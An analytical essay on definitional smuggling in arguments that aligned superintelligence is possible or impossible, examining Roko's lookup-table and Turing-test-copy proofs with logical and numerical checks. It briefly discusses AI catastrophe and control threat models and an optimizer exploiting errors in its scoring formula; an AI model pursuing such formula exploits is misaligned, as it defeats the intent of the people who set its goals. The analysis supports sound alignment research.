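# Definitional smuggling in arguments that aligned superintelligence is possible or impossible

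## What a definition can and cannot prove

People who write about artificial intelligence disagree over whether an aligned superintelligence could exist. The term means, roughly, a machine far more intelligent than any human that also does what people want or what is good for them. Some writers hold that it may be impossible even in principle, while others claim to have proved that it is possible. Both camps have presented arguments as theorems, with definitions, premises and a conclusion.

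Several of these arguments are valid but settle very little, because their conclusions follow from their definitions of "superintelligence", "aligned", "control" or "best outcome". In definitional smuggling, someone defines a key term so that a disputed conclusion follows, proves the conclusion, and then reads it in the term's ordinary sense, or lets readers do so. This need not be deliberate, and authors probably fool themselves at least as often as they fool others.

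### The ordinary meanings

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could then design a better one still. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control. Gizmodo noted that writers who cite Good often drop this proviso. It shows that he treated control as a question his definition left open.

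In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. He left open what it is made of and whether it is conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do worse than a single brain at many things, such as holding a real-time conversation. His later book *Superintelligence* defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, which is the ordinary sense of the word today.

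Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets a slightly stricter standard in *Superintelligent*. He requires performance well above all humans in every cognitive domain, or perfect performance where nothing better is possible. The second clause covers cases like tic-tac-toe, where even a superintelligence can only draw against a careful player.

All these definitions concern ability. None of them specifies what the machine's goals are, whether anyone can direct it, or how it would affect the world.

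"Aligned" is much less settled. In the ordinary sense, an aligned system does what the relevant people want, or what is good for them, and these can differ because people sometimes want things that are bad for them. The standard for alignment also varies widely. The strictest version requires a machine that does everything people want and nothing they don't. Yudkowsky (2022) sets one of the lowest standards in *AGI ruin*, a list of 43 reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level ability or better, to be lethal. In the edited text, MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he says he is not asking for provable alignment, alignment with exact human values, or certainty that nobody dies. He would accept a powerful AGI that carries out some pivotal engineering task with a less than fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people, and he counts the problem as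 solved if anyone survives.

A proof that no machine can meet a strict definition of aligned superintelligence doesn't rule out a machine that meets a weaker one. If a proof shows only that some machine can meet the weaker definition, it offers little reassurance to someone who wanted the strict one.

It may not be clear what successful alignment would look like. Conitzer uses an analogy to explore this, because humans cannot give examples of options that humans could never have dreamed of. He supposes that ants had somehow aligned humans with ants' interests, writes imaginary memoirs of humans aligned in various ways, and finds no version that looks completely satisfactory from the ants' side. This is a reason to be suspicious of arguments that treat "aligned" as a word with one obvious meaning, but it doesn't prove that alignment is impossible.

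### Senses of "possible"

"Cannot" is also ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) opens with ten true sentences of this sort, including that no one can be both a bachelor and married, that nothing can travel faster than light, that one cannot get from London to New York in under an hour, and that you cannot leave the palace. The first is true because of what a word means, the second because of a law of nature, the third because of the state of aircraft engineering, and the fourth because a door is locked. A speaker can accept a "cannot" claim in one sense while rejecting it in another.

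The claim that aligned superintelligence is possible can mean that it is logically possible, physically possible, or feasible. Something is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. It is physically possible if the laws of nature permit it. It is feasible if actual people could build it with the resources and knowledge they can obtain, in the time they have. Whatever is feasible is physically possible, and whatever is physically possible is logically possible, but the reverse is not true in either case. For example, a signal that travels faster than light is logically possible but physically impossible.

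A proof that aligned superintelligence is contradictory would rule it out in every sense of "possible", whereas a proof that it is free of contradiction would establish only that it is possible in the weakest sense, which is compatible with nobody ever building one.

Even showing that a definition is free of contradiction is harder than it looks, because a description can seem coherent and still describe something that could not have existed. Many philosophers, following Saul Kripke, hold that gold could not have had any atomic number but 79, yet nobody could have learned this by reasoning alone, without chemistry.

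People also use "may" only to express ignorance. Until mathematicians settle a conjecture, it may be true or false for all anyone knows, although most philosophers think it is either necessarily true or necessarily false. People often say "aligned superintelligence may be impossible" in this sense. They are unsure whether a solution exists, but they aren't claiming to have found an obstacle.

Yudkowsky, probably the best-known pessimist about alignment, is unusually explicit about what he means by "cannot". He writes that none of the problems on his list "is about anything being impossible in principle". He thinks that if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, with all the simple ideas that turn out to work, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He illustrates this with neural networks, which most researchers built for decades with sigmoids,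 S-shaped functions that pass training signals poorly through many layers. Much later the field adopted the ReLU, a far simpler function that returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, and it worked much better. Yudkowsky worries that people will face the dangerous case with the equivalent of sigmoids and get no second attempt. He claims that, as things are going, nobody will have working solutions to the problems on his list ready "in time on the first critical try".

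He could therefore accept every proof that an aligned superintelligence is possible in principle without withdrawing any of the 43 points. Refuting a proof of impossibility wouldn't weaken them either.

### Kinds of definition

A stipulative definition gives a term a meaning for the purposes of an argument, whether or not anyone else uses it that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) gives an invented example: let a "raimex" be a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. We can then be certain, without investigation, that raimexes are rational, but we haven't learned whether any exist or whether a given creature is one.

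A reportive definition (the encyclopedia calls it "descriptive") is meant to capture a meaning that a term already has, so it can be wrong. If a philosopher defines "knowledge" and someone produces a clear case of knowledge that the definition leaves out, that case counts against the definition. Actual cases are the easiest test, but merely possible ones count too, which is why philosophers spend so much time on imaginary cases. Someone who stipulates a definition can set such counterexamples aside, but their results then hold only for the stipulated notion.

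People also define terms to win arguments. In 1938 the philosopher Charles Stevenson called this "persuasive definition", which means changing what a familiar word describes while keeping its emotional charge. In his example, A says that a mutual friend lacks culture because he has little education and makes few literary references. B replies that the friend has imagination, sensitivity and originality, and is therefore a man of deeper culture than most. B still uses "culture" as praise, but for different qualities. *Persuasive Definition* (Aberdein, 1997) quotes a cruder example from Aldous Huxley, in which "true temperance" means a bottle of claret with each meal and three double whiskies after dinner.

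*Definition (4)*, an entry from the French language laboratory ICAR, fairly criticizes Stevenson for treating only B as the persuader in his example. A's bookish notion of culture also narrowed a vague word, but it had tradition behind it. Definitions on both sides of the AI debate can persuade in the same way, because "aligned" and "safe" still sound reassuring, and "uncontrollable" still sounds alarming, however an author defines them.

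Aberdein thinks persuasive definition can be legitimate. Gandhi is supposed to have defined victory as an outcome in which the defeated feel no hatred for the victor, and hardly anyone feels cheated by that. Aberdein requires the definer to say clearly which theory the new meaning comes from and to justify the change. If a later argument depends on the new meaning, the definer must also explain why they attached it to the disputed word instead of coining a new one. This demanding standard is worth remembering whenever a theorem about a precisely defined class of machines appears under the title "superintelligence".

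Definitional smuggling is close to two old fallacies, begging the question and equivocation. According to Lander University's *Petitio Principii*, an argument begs the question when a premise is equivalent to the conclusion or depends on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows an example from the nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately, which amounts to saying that unlimited freedom of speech benefits the state because it is in the community's interest that everybody may speak without limit. An argument equivocates when it uses one word in two senses as if they were one, as in "The end of a thing is its perfection; death is the end of life; so death is the perfection of life."

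The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes equivocation as a fallacy of ambiguity and begging the question as a fallacy of presumption. Definitional smuggling can be either, depending on how the arguer responds when challenged. An arguer who keeps the stipulated sense throughout begs the question against everyone who uses the word in the ordinary way, while one who returns to the ordinary sense in the conclusion equivocates.

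### How to define something into existence

Logicians traditionally hold stipulative definitions to two requirements. Both concern a language L, such as the language of ordinary arithmetic, and the larger language L+ formed by adding a defined term to L.

- **Eliminability:** for every sentence of L+ there is a sentence of L that is provably equivalent to it in L+. One can always translate the new term away.
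- **Conservativeness:** every sentence of L that one can prove in L+ already had a proof in L. The definition lets one prove nothing new about matters that one can state without the new term.

Nobody, to use the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, can make Mercury larger than Venus by stipulation. Breaches are usually less obvious than that. Suppose someone introduces the name *g* for the greatest prime number:

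*g* = *x* if and only if *x* is prime and no prime is larger than *x*.

This definition implies a false statement about numbers, although it looks like harmless labelling. Since *g* = *g* is a truth of logic, putting *g* in place of *x* lets us infer that *g* is prime and that no prime is larger than *g*. It follows that some number is prime and has no prime above it. That conclusion doesn't contain *g*, so it is a claim of plain arithmetic, and Euclid proved it false. If we multiply together all the primes up to *g* and add one, dividing the result by any of those primes leaves a remainder of one, so its prime factors must all be larger than *g*.

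The mistake was to name something before proving that exactly one thing fits the description. Classical logic requires this proof because it assumes that every name refers to something. The proof must also rule out a second match, because otherwise the definition can imply something false. For example, if *p* is defined as the prime between 10 and 20, then both 11 and 13 fit, so *p* = 11 and *p* = 13, which implies that 11 = 13.

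Defining a predicate doesn't require proving that anything satisfies it. One can define "*x* is a greatest prime" and then prove that no number is one. Likewise, an author can say what would make a machine an aligned superintelligence without proving that such a machine exists. The problem arises when an author writes "*the* best outcome" or "*the* machine that brings it about" and derives properties of something nobody has shown to exist. Anselm and Descartes also argued for the existence of God from a definition, and critics have disputed ever since whether a definition can prove that something exists.

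Philosophers disagree about the rule against non-conservative definitions. Gottlob Frege tried to derive arithmetic from logic and definitions, but his definition of number proved inconsistent. One consequence of it survives, known as Hume's Principle: the number of Fs equals the number of Gs exactly when the Fs can be paired one-to-one with the Gs. Added to second-order logic (logic that can generalise over properties as well as objects), the principle is consistent and yields all of ordinary arithmetic. Some philosophers regard it as a definition of "the number of", but it lets one prove, for any *n*, that at least *n* objects exist, so as a definition it is non-conservative. George Boolos showed the danger of accepting such definitions by constructing a principle of the same form that is consistent alone but contradicts Hume's Principle. Defenders have answered with weaker or more careful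 versions of the conservativeness requirement, and the debate continues. For the cases here, it is enough that anyone whose definition breaks the rule takes on the burden of proof.

A definition can satisfy both requirements and still mislead. Suppose "superintelligence" means a machine that multiplies hundred-digit numbers faster than any person. This is a legitimate stipulation, and it follows that harmless superintelligences exist, because laptops are harmless and fit the definition. The definition itself adds no factual claim about laptops. But a reader who has Bostrom's sense of the word in mind will misunderstand the sentence "harmless superintelligences exist".

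### Three ways to carry an argument, and three checks

In the debate over aligned superintelligence, a definition can replace an argument in three main ways. It may presuppose that something exists, as with the greatest prime. Its meaning may change between the proof and the conclusion, as with the laptops. A proof that identifies an aligned superintelligence with a suitable lookup table raises this worry, and so does the argument that a superintelligence is uncontrollable by definition. Finally, a definition may set a standard that nobody needs. If "controlled" means that the operator can predict every move, then a chess program that beats its programmer is not controlled, even though she can close it at any time.

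Three checks help to find these faults. They are home-made, put together for the cases that follow, and have no official standing in logic.

The *substitution check* applies eliminability, the principle that a defined term can be replaced by its definition. The reader replaces the key term in the conclusion with the definition used in the proof, then checks whether the result is still the claim in dispute. If a proof defines a superintelligence as a machine that multiplies numbers quickly, "harmless superintelligences exist" becomes "harmless machines that multiply numbers quickly exist", which nobody doubted.

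The *rival-meaning check* tests whether a proof still holds when its key term has the meaning that the argument's opponents intend. If "superintelligence" has Bostrom's sense instead of the arithmetical one, the laptop no longer counts as a superintelligence and the proof fails. The check also applies to arguments for impossibility. A proof that no one can predict everything a superintelligence does doesn't show that no one can stop it, which is what some people mean by control.

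The *trivial-case check* is to look for something obviously irrelevant that meets a definition, or something obviously relevant that fails it. Yudkowsky's example of the first is a sponge, which does nothing dangerous but doesn't stop anyone else from building something that does. A definition of "safe AI" that a sponge meets has left out whatever made safe AI hard to get. Competent humans are a convenient test for the second. If no surgeon, pilot or trustworthy employee could satisfy a definition of "controlled" or "reliable", we learn little about machines from a proof that they can't satisfy it either.

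The checks test whether a proof is as important as its wording suggests. A proof that fails a check can still be valid. The theorem about fast multipliers, for example, is true.

### Definitions that earn their keep

An argument isn't suspect just because it rests on a definition, since every theorem rests on one. A mathematician can define a group and then prove something about all groups without smuggling in the conclusion.

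We can also learn a great deal about an informal notion from some of the stipulated notions that replace it. Definitions of this kind preserve the central uses of a term and stipulate the rest. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called them explications. A standard example is the ordered pair, where set theorists define the pair ⟨*x*, *y*⟩ as the set {{*x*}, {*x*, *y*}}. This definition has odd consequences, for instance that *x* is a member of a member of the pair. They don't matter, because people need two pairs to be identical exactly when their first components match and their second components match, and the definition guarantees that.

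Alan Turing's 1936 account of computation is the most impressive example and the most relevant to AI. Turing started from a person calculating with pencil and paper, who can take in only a limited number of symbols at a glance and be in only a limited number of states of mind, and reduced this to an abstract machine. Other logicians proposed definitions of what one can calculate by following rules that looked quite different but turned out to pick out the same functions. Because Turing's definition matches the informal idea of calculation so well, a proof that no Turing machine can perform some task is widely taken to show that no mechanical procedure can. We can therefore learn something new about the world from a proof that depends on a definition throughout.

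Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, attempted something similar for intelligence. They collected experts' informal definitions, extracted what seemed to be the essential features, and turned those into a mathematical measure. It is debatable whether the measure captures what people care about in the word, and any explication should be debated on that question.

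## The existence proof that uses a lookup table

In September 2024, a writer known as Roko published "A Nonconstructive Existence Proof of Aligned Superintelligence" on the forum LessWrong. He had seen many people claim that aligned superintelligence may not be possible even in principle, and he set out to prove them wrong. A nonconstructive existence proof shows that something exists without showing how to find or build it. For example, at least two people in any crowd of 400 share a birthday, because a year has at most 366 days, but we can't tell from this which people they are.

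### The argument step by step

These steps follow Roko's statements in the discussion under his post, where he defended the argument against several commenters.

1. People can bring about many different outcomes. Roko calls an outcome "generically realizable" if a group of human advisors could realize it, with some wiggle room for small deviations.
2. There are finitely many such outcomes. Each has a list of instructions for bringing it about, and Roko assumes that no list needs more bits than there are neurons in all the human brains on Earth.
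3. One of these outcomes is the best.
4. Some lookup table yields it. A lookup table gives a fixed output for every possible input, so one can imagine filling it in with whatever the advisors would say or do in each situation.
5. Any such table is equivalent to a finite Boolean circuit, a network of AND, OR and NOT gates without loops.
6. Any superintelligence is also a finite circuit, because it would be a computation, and our best physics seems to allow only a finite amount of computation in the universe.
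7. The table is therefore an aligned superintelligence, so an aligned superintelligence exists.

Roko defines "alignment" as "the transmission of a preference ordering to an action sequence", so a machine counts as aligned if its actions produce the top-ranked outcome.

The claim that there are finitely many outcomes is easy to check. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and there are about eight billion people, which gives roughly 7 × 10^20 neurons. There are 2^(B+1) − 1 strings of at most B bits, so there are at most about 2^(7 × 10^20) instruction lists. This number is finite, and any finite set that people can rank has a member that no other member beats. Roko assumes that people's preferences provide such a ranking.

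The step from table to circuit is also sound. Suppose a table has two input bits, *a* and *b*, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Two of its four rows output 1, and the matching circuit is (*a* AND NOT *b*) OR (NOT *a* AND *b*). We can convert any table the same way, by writing one AND gate for each row whose output is 1, joining these gates with an OR gate, and repeating this for every output bit.

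### From some circuit to some superintelligence

The argument's last step is invalid. Every superintelligence is a finite circuit, and so is the table, but it doesn't follow that the table is a superintelligence. An aligned table therefore doesn't show that a superintelligence can be aligned.

One commenter pointed out that Roko had shown only that some computational process has a certain property, and then concluded that some superintelligence has it. If he had shown that every computational process has the property, it would follow that every superintelligence does.

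The commenter added a parody, admitting that it was somewhat unfair. Suppose some method achieved the best possible outcome. We wouldn't want a superintelligence to do anything beyond that, so we could call the method "a superintelligence". Therefore, a superintelligence can produce the best possible outcome. The commenter also imagined someone who defines a superintelligence as a computer with a clock speed above some number N and then argues convincingly that such a computer can lead to good outcomes. That argument shouldn't reassure anyone worried about superintelligence in the usual sense.

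Roko replied that people use the word "superintelligence" without defining it precisely. In his view, any computation that gets you the best possible outcome counts as a superintelligence. He didn't think anyone would disagree, and he asked the commenter what other properties a superintelligence must have.

This reply makes the argument valid. With the added premise that whatever achieves the best outcome is a superintelligence, the table qualifies as one. The argument then no longer needs the premise that every superintelligence is a finite circuit. Roko and another commenter debated that premise at length, including whether the universe is computable and whether parallel branches of a quantum multiverse matter.

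The added premise settles the disputed question by definition. People who doubt that aligned superintelligence is possible suspect that a machine can't have very great ability and also produce good results. Roko's premise counts any machine with good enough results as superintelligent. The table is then both aligned and superintelligent simply because it yields the best outcome, so the word "superintelligence" adds nothing to the conclusion.

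Under the substitution check, we replace "aligned superintelligence" with what the proof used, and the conclusion becomes "some computational process would bring about the best outcome that people could bring about." Hardly anyone had denied this. The commenter who wrote the parody had already granted that a machine can produce any output that humans can.

For the rival-meaning check, we compare Roko's definitions with those that pessimists use. *The Problem*, an essay by MIRI, defines artificial superintelligence as AI that "substantially surpasses humans in all capacities", including economic, scientific and military ones. *The IABIED statement is not literally true* quotes a slightly looser definition from the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which requires only that a mind far outdo every human at "almost every sort of steering and prediction task". Roko's table copies the responses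 of a group of people, so it does one job as well as they would have, but nothing in the proof shows that it would do anything better than they could. A second commenter also pointed out that a proof from Roko's own definitions doesn't refute people who have other definitions in mind. Roko answered, "I don't see how anyone could possibly argue with my definitions."

The argument does worst on the trivial-case check. Every outcome in the proof comes with a list of instructions, so there is a program, consisting of a text file and a print command, that ignores its input and prints the list for the best outcome. If people would follow the list, this program achieves the best outcome, and by Roko's premise it is a superintelligence.

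Roko offered his premise only as a sufficient condition. If achieving the best outcome were also necessary for superintelligence, a misaligned superintelligence would be impossible by definition.

His premise still has some appeal, I think because "achieves" is ambiguous. We would expect a machine that reliably reached the best outcome in any situation we put it in to be extremely intelligent. Legg and Hutter proposed a similar measure, which scores an agent on how well it achieves goals across a wide range of environments. The printing program achieves the best outcome only in the much weaker sense that it happens to contain the right answer, and the proof guarantees only a machine of this kind.

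### What the table does establish

Without the word "superintelligence", the argument still supports the modest claim that for any outcome a group of people could bring about by their responses, some input-output function would bring it about too. Roko came close to saying this when someone objected that people couldn't check a real superintelligence's plans. He replied that he was merely showing that AIs can reach any state that humans can, and that it was fine if they could reach more.

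The claim is weak but informative. It counts against the view that good outcomes depend on responses that only a human mind could supply, since a machine that gave the same responses would have the same effects. The claim needs qualifying, though, because some outcomes are defined partly by who made the decisions. If the best outcome is one in which people govern themselves without machines, a machine that issues all the right decrees doesn't bring it about.

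Roko thought he had shown more than this. He said that until he wrote the proof, aligned superintelligence could have been logically impossible. The parody's author agreed that it probably isn't, but for other reasons. A theorem of logic guarantees that any description without a contradiction has a model, meaning a mathematical structure in which something fits the description. As the commenter noted, this doesn't establish that we live in such a model. Roko's proof shows only that his own notion of aligned superintelligence contains no contradiction, so it doesn't rule out a contradiction in the ordinary notion.

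### Whether anything could implement it

A function is a mathematical object, and there may be no physical machine that implements it. The same commenter used a counting argument to show this. Suppose a region of space can be in N possible states. There are 2^N ways to assign a 0 or a 1 to each state, and 2^N is always larger than N. With three states, for example, there are eight functions. Any device that implements a function is itself one of the N states, so there are too few states to implement every function.

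Roko first replied that all the sets in question are finite, which the commenter had already taken into account. He then said he had claimed only that the function exists, not that a state has to implement it. The commenter's answer seems right to me. If the function exists but nothing could implement it or any other function that would do the job, then aligned superintelligence is impossible. The counting argument shows that "the function exists" and "a machine that computes it could exist" are different claims, and Roko's proof establishes only the first. The argument doesn't show that aligned superintelligence is impossible, because the good function may be one that a device can implement.

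The size of the table is a more concrete obstacle. Take an input of 300 bits, which is less than 38 characters of ordinary text, or about the length of a short question. A table with one row for every possible input has

2^300 ≈ 2 × 10^90 rows.

The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so each atom would have to store about twenty billion rows of the table. A table for camera input would need far more rows. A one-megapixel photograph with 24 bits per pixel has 24 million bits, so the number of possible photographs has more than seven million digits.

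The function may still be within reach, because programs can compute some functions without storing their tables. The table for multiplying two 150-bit numbers also has 2 × 10^90 rows, but schoolchildren learn a method that replaces it. However, there are 2^(2^300) functions from 300 input bits to one output bit, and fewer than 2^k programs shorter than *k* bits, so nearly all of these functions have no program much shorter than their table. It is a substantive question whether a function that yields excellent outcomes is among the exceptions.

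There is some reason for optimism here, since the human brains that produce the advisors' responses fit in skulls. Roko appealed to something like this in answering another commenter, who objected that a real machine has to produce the right output at the right moment and that its waste heat also affects the world, so the proof would have to show that all its effects together are good. Roko replied that a mathematical object has, in effect, infinitely fast computing power. He added that he could also argue for a "functional approximation" of the table that would fit easily in the world, think faster than human brains and emit less heat than a team of human advisors.

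The commenter answered that the problem didn't depend on the size of the side effects. If running a machine changes the world it is trying to steer, then the right output depends on the effects of computing that output, and an accurate description of the machine has to solve an equation that refers to itself. For example, a computer that forecasts the temperature of its own room has to allow for the heat it gives off while computing the forecast. Such equations often have solutions, and the forecaster could measure how warm it runs, but someone has to show that a solution exists in the case at hand. Roko replied that his proof concerned a disembodied superintelligence with no physical footprint.

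This concession matters because some people who think alignment is impossible base their argument on the footprint. *The control problem: unsolved or unsolvable?* asks whether any reasoning inside an AI could keep the physical side effects of its hardware, which feed back on one another chaotically, aimed at desirable outcomes. That worry may well be mistaken. Comparing the machine with a team of human advisors is a sensible way to start answering it, although hardware has effects besides heat, such as those of making and powering it. A table without hardware doesn't address the worry.

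Even if a compact version of the function exists, somebody has to find it. The textbook from the future that Yudkowsky imagines in *AGI ruin* already exists in Roko's sense, because it is one of the finitely many strings of, say, a million characters, just as the table is one of finitely many tables. Nobody knows which string it is, and proving that it is on the list doesn't help anyone write it.

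Another participant in the discussion sketched a constructive version, which starts with building a superintelligence that can model humans and the world extremely accurately over long periods. The machine would estimate how desirable a representative sample of people would find each possible state of the world. It would give less weight to the judgments of people who were drunk, sick or addicted, and would correct for how people would change their minds after learning more. It would average the results, subtract a margin for its own uncertainty, pick the state with the highest score and work out a reliable plan for reaching it. The last step is "Profit", a joke about plans that leave out the crucial part.

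One objection to this sketch was that searching for the highest score is dangerous. If parents choose among 20 local childminders by dividing quality by cost, little can go wrong. If they search for the highest score among all possible arrangements of matter in eight cubic metres, they will probably find something that exploits an error in the formula and is nothing like a childminder. The sketch's author answered that the margin for uncertainty should grow with the size of the search. Choosing among 20 options takes just over 4 bits of selection, while choosing among all arrangements of that much matter takes many times 6 × 10^23 bits (Avogadro's number), so the second search must stay far closer to what the machine already understands well. I don't know whether that correction would work, but it is at least an attempt at the hard part of the problem, which the nonconstructive proof leaves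 out.

### Outcomes and processes

Another commenter thought Roko's argument was too static, because people want certain conditions to hold indefinitely, such as a small chance of catastrophe, rather than wanting the world to reach a certain state and stop. The commenter also objected to circuits without loops, since a superintelligence would act repeatedly and might modify itself.

Roko replied that the same arguments work for processes as well as states. He is right for any limited stretch of time, because the table can list an output for each complete history of inputs so far, rather than for each input. A machine that receives ten bits at a time for thirty rounds has 2^300 possible histories by the end, so its table is as large as the earlier one but still finite. This deals with the missing loops, but it doesn't cover a requirement that must hold forever, unless there is a limit on how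 long the machine can run.

The commenter had a deeper objection, which was that people who call alignment impossible mean something the proof doesn't address. The commenter put it forward as a logical possibility without endorsing it:

- Some courses of events keep the chance of very bad things small.
- None of those courses of events contains a superintelligence.

The commenter imagined, for example, a universe in which even cautious experiments in quantum gravity can destroy everything nearby. Advanced machines might reasonably judge such an experiment safe and be wrong. A less intelligent civilization could never run the experiment, so it would survive.

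Roko tried to refute this with a lookup table. He asked whether a sufficiently wise team of humans could keep the chance of very bad things small. If so, he argued, some lookup table encodes the same function, so an AI could do it too, and the claim is "provably false". The commenter replied that the humans wouldn't be producing the safe world, because they would just be too impotent to wreck it. Roko answered that an AI can also be impotent, and the commenter replied that it is then not "superintelligence".

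The quantum gravity example shows why the refutation fails. Suppose we live in the universe it describes, and every machine far more capable than people eventually runs the fatal experiment. A table that imitates cautious people still exists there as a function, and it doesn't destroy anything. But it isn't far more capable than people, so it isn't a counterexample to the claim that superintelligence leads to disaster. Roko's surviving claim and the impossibility claim are both true in this universe, so the first can't refute the second. Nobody has given a good reason to think our universe is like this, and the commenter considered it unlikely.

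### A machine that refrains

The best argument for possibility in the discussion came from a disagreement over the word "all". The commenter who raised the unlucky universe had defined a superintelligence as something able to beat humans "in all endeavours by miles". When Roko asked how many humans, the commenter said ten billion. The commenter also held that a machine that never modified itself in an exploratory way wouldn't be superintelligent.

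Roko pointed out that these two requirements conflict. Not doing AI research is also an endeavour, so a machine that beats humans at everything must be able to refrain from AI research for as long as the universe lasts. The commenter accepted that such a machine was logically possible.

They then argued about whether a superintelligence must be able to disable itself. The commenter said a machine that permanently disabled itself would stop being a superintelligence, just as if it had self-destructed, and that one can't be good at being impotent. Roko replied that if a machine is worse than a human at permanently disabling itself, there is a task at which it is subhuman, so it doesn't meet the definition. He also thought the definition was poor because it assumes that every problem has a single scale of difficulty.

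This is less of a paradox than it seems, because having an ability doesn't require using it. The rest of the puzzle depends on how strictly we read "all". The definition in *The Problem* is open to the same quibble because it refers to all capacities. Yudkowsky and Soares require superiority only at almost every sort of task, so a mind that couldn't switch itself off could still count as a superintelligence under their definition.

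After conceding Roko's point, the commenter restated it as an "informal theorem" with two premises. The first is that a system far more capable than humans should also be better at refraining from using its capabilities. The second is that "aligned" means not making things notably worse. The commenter concluded that a superintelligence can be aligned, because it can choose not to act. The commenter upvoted Roko's post because of this argument, but still disliked the formal technique.

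I think the lookup-table proof is better than the formal proof because it uses "superintelligence" for a being of superhuman ability. But it moves too quickly from what a machine can do to what it does. A locksmith is better than most people at breaking into houses and is also able to refrain, but we can't infer from this whether a particular locksmith does refrain. To show that an aligned superintelligence is possible, we need a possible machine that has the abilities and doesn't use them.

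Suppose there is a function that would outperform humans at everything when asked. A second function gives the same answers to any input that begins with a certain password, and gives no output otherwise. If the first function exists, so does the second. A machine that computes the second function has superhuman abilities in the sense that it would display them if someone typed the password, but if nobody ever does, it does nothing with them. This machine is much closer than Roko's table to what people ordinarily mean by a harmless superintelligence. People who think a superintelligence must explore and act on its own initiative will say that it doesn't qualify, and people who worry about side effects will point out that it still needs hardware.

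The proof's weakness is its use of the word "aligned". Yudkowsky's sponge doesn't make things notably worse either. Another commenter accepted that an "aligned" superintelligence that does nothing isn't technically a contradiction, but said nobody would be satisfied with one in practice. An idle machine fails even Yudkowsky's low standard, which requires it to carry out some pivotal task.

Roko's proof uses a demanding standard of alignment, the best outcome that people could reach, but requires almost no superintelligence. The argument from refraining requires superhuman ability and almost no alignment. People who doubt that aligned superintelligence is possible are thinking of a machine that meets both requirements by using its superhuman abilities to do good.

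## The argument that replaces every human with a copy

On 31 December 2024, about three months after the lookup-table proof, Roko posted a second argument, *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI*. It starts from machines that behave like particular people rather than from a mathematical object. He argued that if such machines can exist, an organisation made up of them would be a "provably aligned/friendly superintelligence".

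### The strong Turing test

In the usual version of Turing's test, a machine passes if a human interrogator can't correctly identify it after a few minutes of conversation. *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* (2018) calls a machine "behaviorally aligned" if it behaves indistinguishably from a human. The paper treats value alignment as a special case of behavioral alignment, because moral behaviors are a subset of all behaviors.

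Roko's strong form is much more demanding. For any human H, there must be a machine m(H) that no detector can statistically tell from H by the information they put out. The detector may be any combination of machines and humans that uses at most 10^35 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer). It compares many copies of H, each living through about a year from a slightly different start (sleepy, tipsy, distracted), with a similar collection of runs of m(H). The machine must therefore do the same things as H with the same frequencies, but it doesn't have to predict what H will do on a given day. The LessWrong version of the post sets the limit at 10^30 FLOP, which is 100,000 times lower.

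Roko supports the assumption by arguing that the brain is a computer in the way that the heart is a pump. It computes some function that could run on other hardware. Brains are noisy, but he thinks they must correct most of the noise, or people couldn't sustain long, coherent trains of thought.

He then gives two definitions of "friendly" or "aligned":

- Under the status-quo definition, an AI is friendly if it gives us the same distribution of outcomes as continuing the current system of human government.
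- Under the best-team definition, an AI is friendly relative to a utility function U, which scores outcomes, if it gets the same distribution of scores as the best possible human team. The team may have at most 10 billion members and roughly the material resources that Earth has now.

### One office-holder at a time

The proof for the status-quo definition replaces people with copies one at a time, starting at the top of the world's organisation chart with someone like the President of the United States. Suppose that swapping the President for a copy made a statistically detectable difference to how the world turned out. The rest of the world would then be a detector that the copy had failed to fool, which contradicts the assumption that the copy would fool it. So the swap makes no detectable difference. The same reasoning applies to the next person, whose surroundings now include one copy,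 and so on until copies hold every position of formal or informal control.

For the best-team definition, the proof starts with the best possible team in charge and replaces its members in the same way.

Roko adds that nobody would have to remove the office-holders. We could feed the copies information from the world and carry out their decisions through, for example, robotic police and soldiers. But this is not quite the world of the proof, because the former office-holders would still be around, and people who knew that copies governed them might behave differently.

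### How small differences add up

Cryptographers call this kind of proof a hybrid argument. Irpan (2016), in *Hybrid Argument*, explains that it builds a chain of intermediate cases between two things we want to compare. If neighbouring cases differ by a small amount, the two ends differ by at most that amount times the number of steps. Irpan stresses that the argument works only if the steps are small enough.

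Here the intermediate cases are worlds. Let P_i be the distribution of outcomes after copies have replaced *i* people, and let d(P, Q) be the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. If no single replacement shifts any probability by more than ε, then after *n* replacements

d(P_0, P_n) ≤ d(P_0, P_1) + d(P_1, P_2) + … + d(P_(n−1), P_n) ≤ *n*ε.

With eight billion people, the total stays below 1% only if ε is below 0.01 / (8 × 10^9) = 1.25 × 10^−12, or about one part in a trillion. Roko in effect treats ε as zero by moving from "no detectable difference at any stage" to "exactly the same outcome".

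This bound describes the worst case. Errors may cancel, and most people have little influence on history. But copies made by the same process could easily err in the same direction. Suppose 100 million people vote independently, each with a 50% chance of voting for the incumbent, while each of their copies has a 50.1% chance. We would need about a million trial elections to notice this difference in a single voter. But across the electorate, the incumbent gains 100,000 votes on average, while chance typically moves the total by only about 5,000, so the incumbent is almost certain to win what would have been an even race.

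The limit on the detector makes things worse. Detecting a difference of ε in an event's probability generally takes about 1/ε² trials, so telling a coin that lands heads 51% of the time from a fair one takes about 10,000 tosses. For an event with a probability of about 50%, detecting a difference of 1.25 × 10^−12 takes about 6 × 10^23 trials, and each trial is a run of the world when the detector is the rest of the world.

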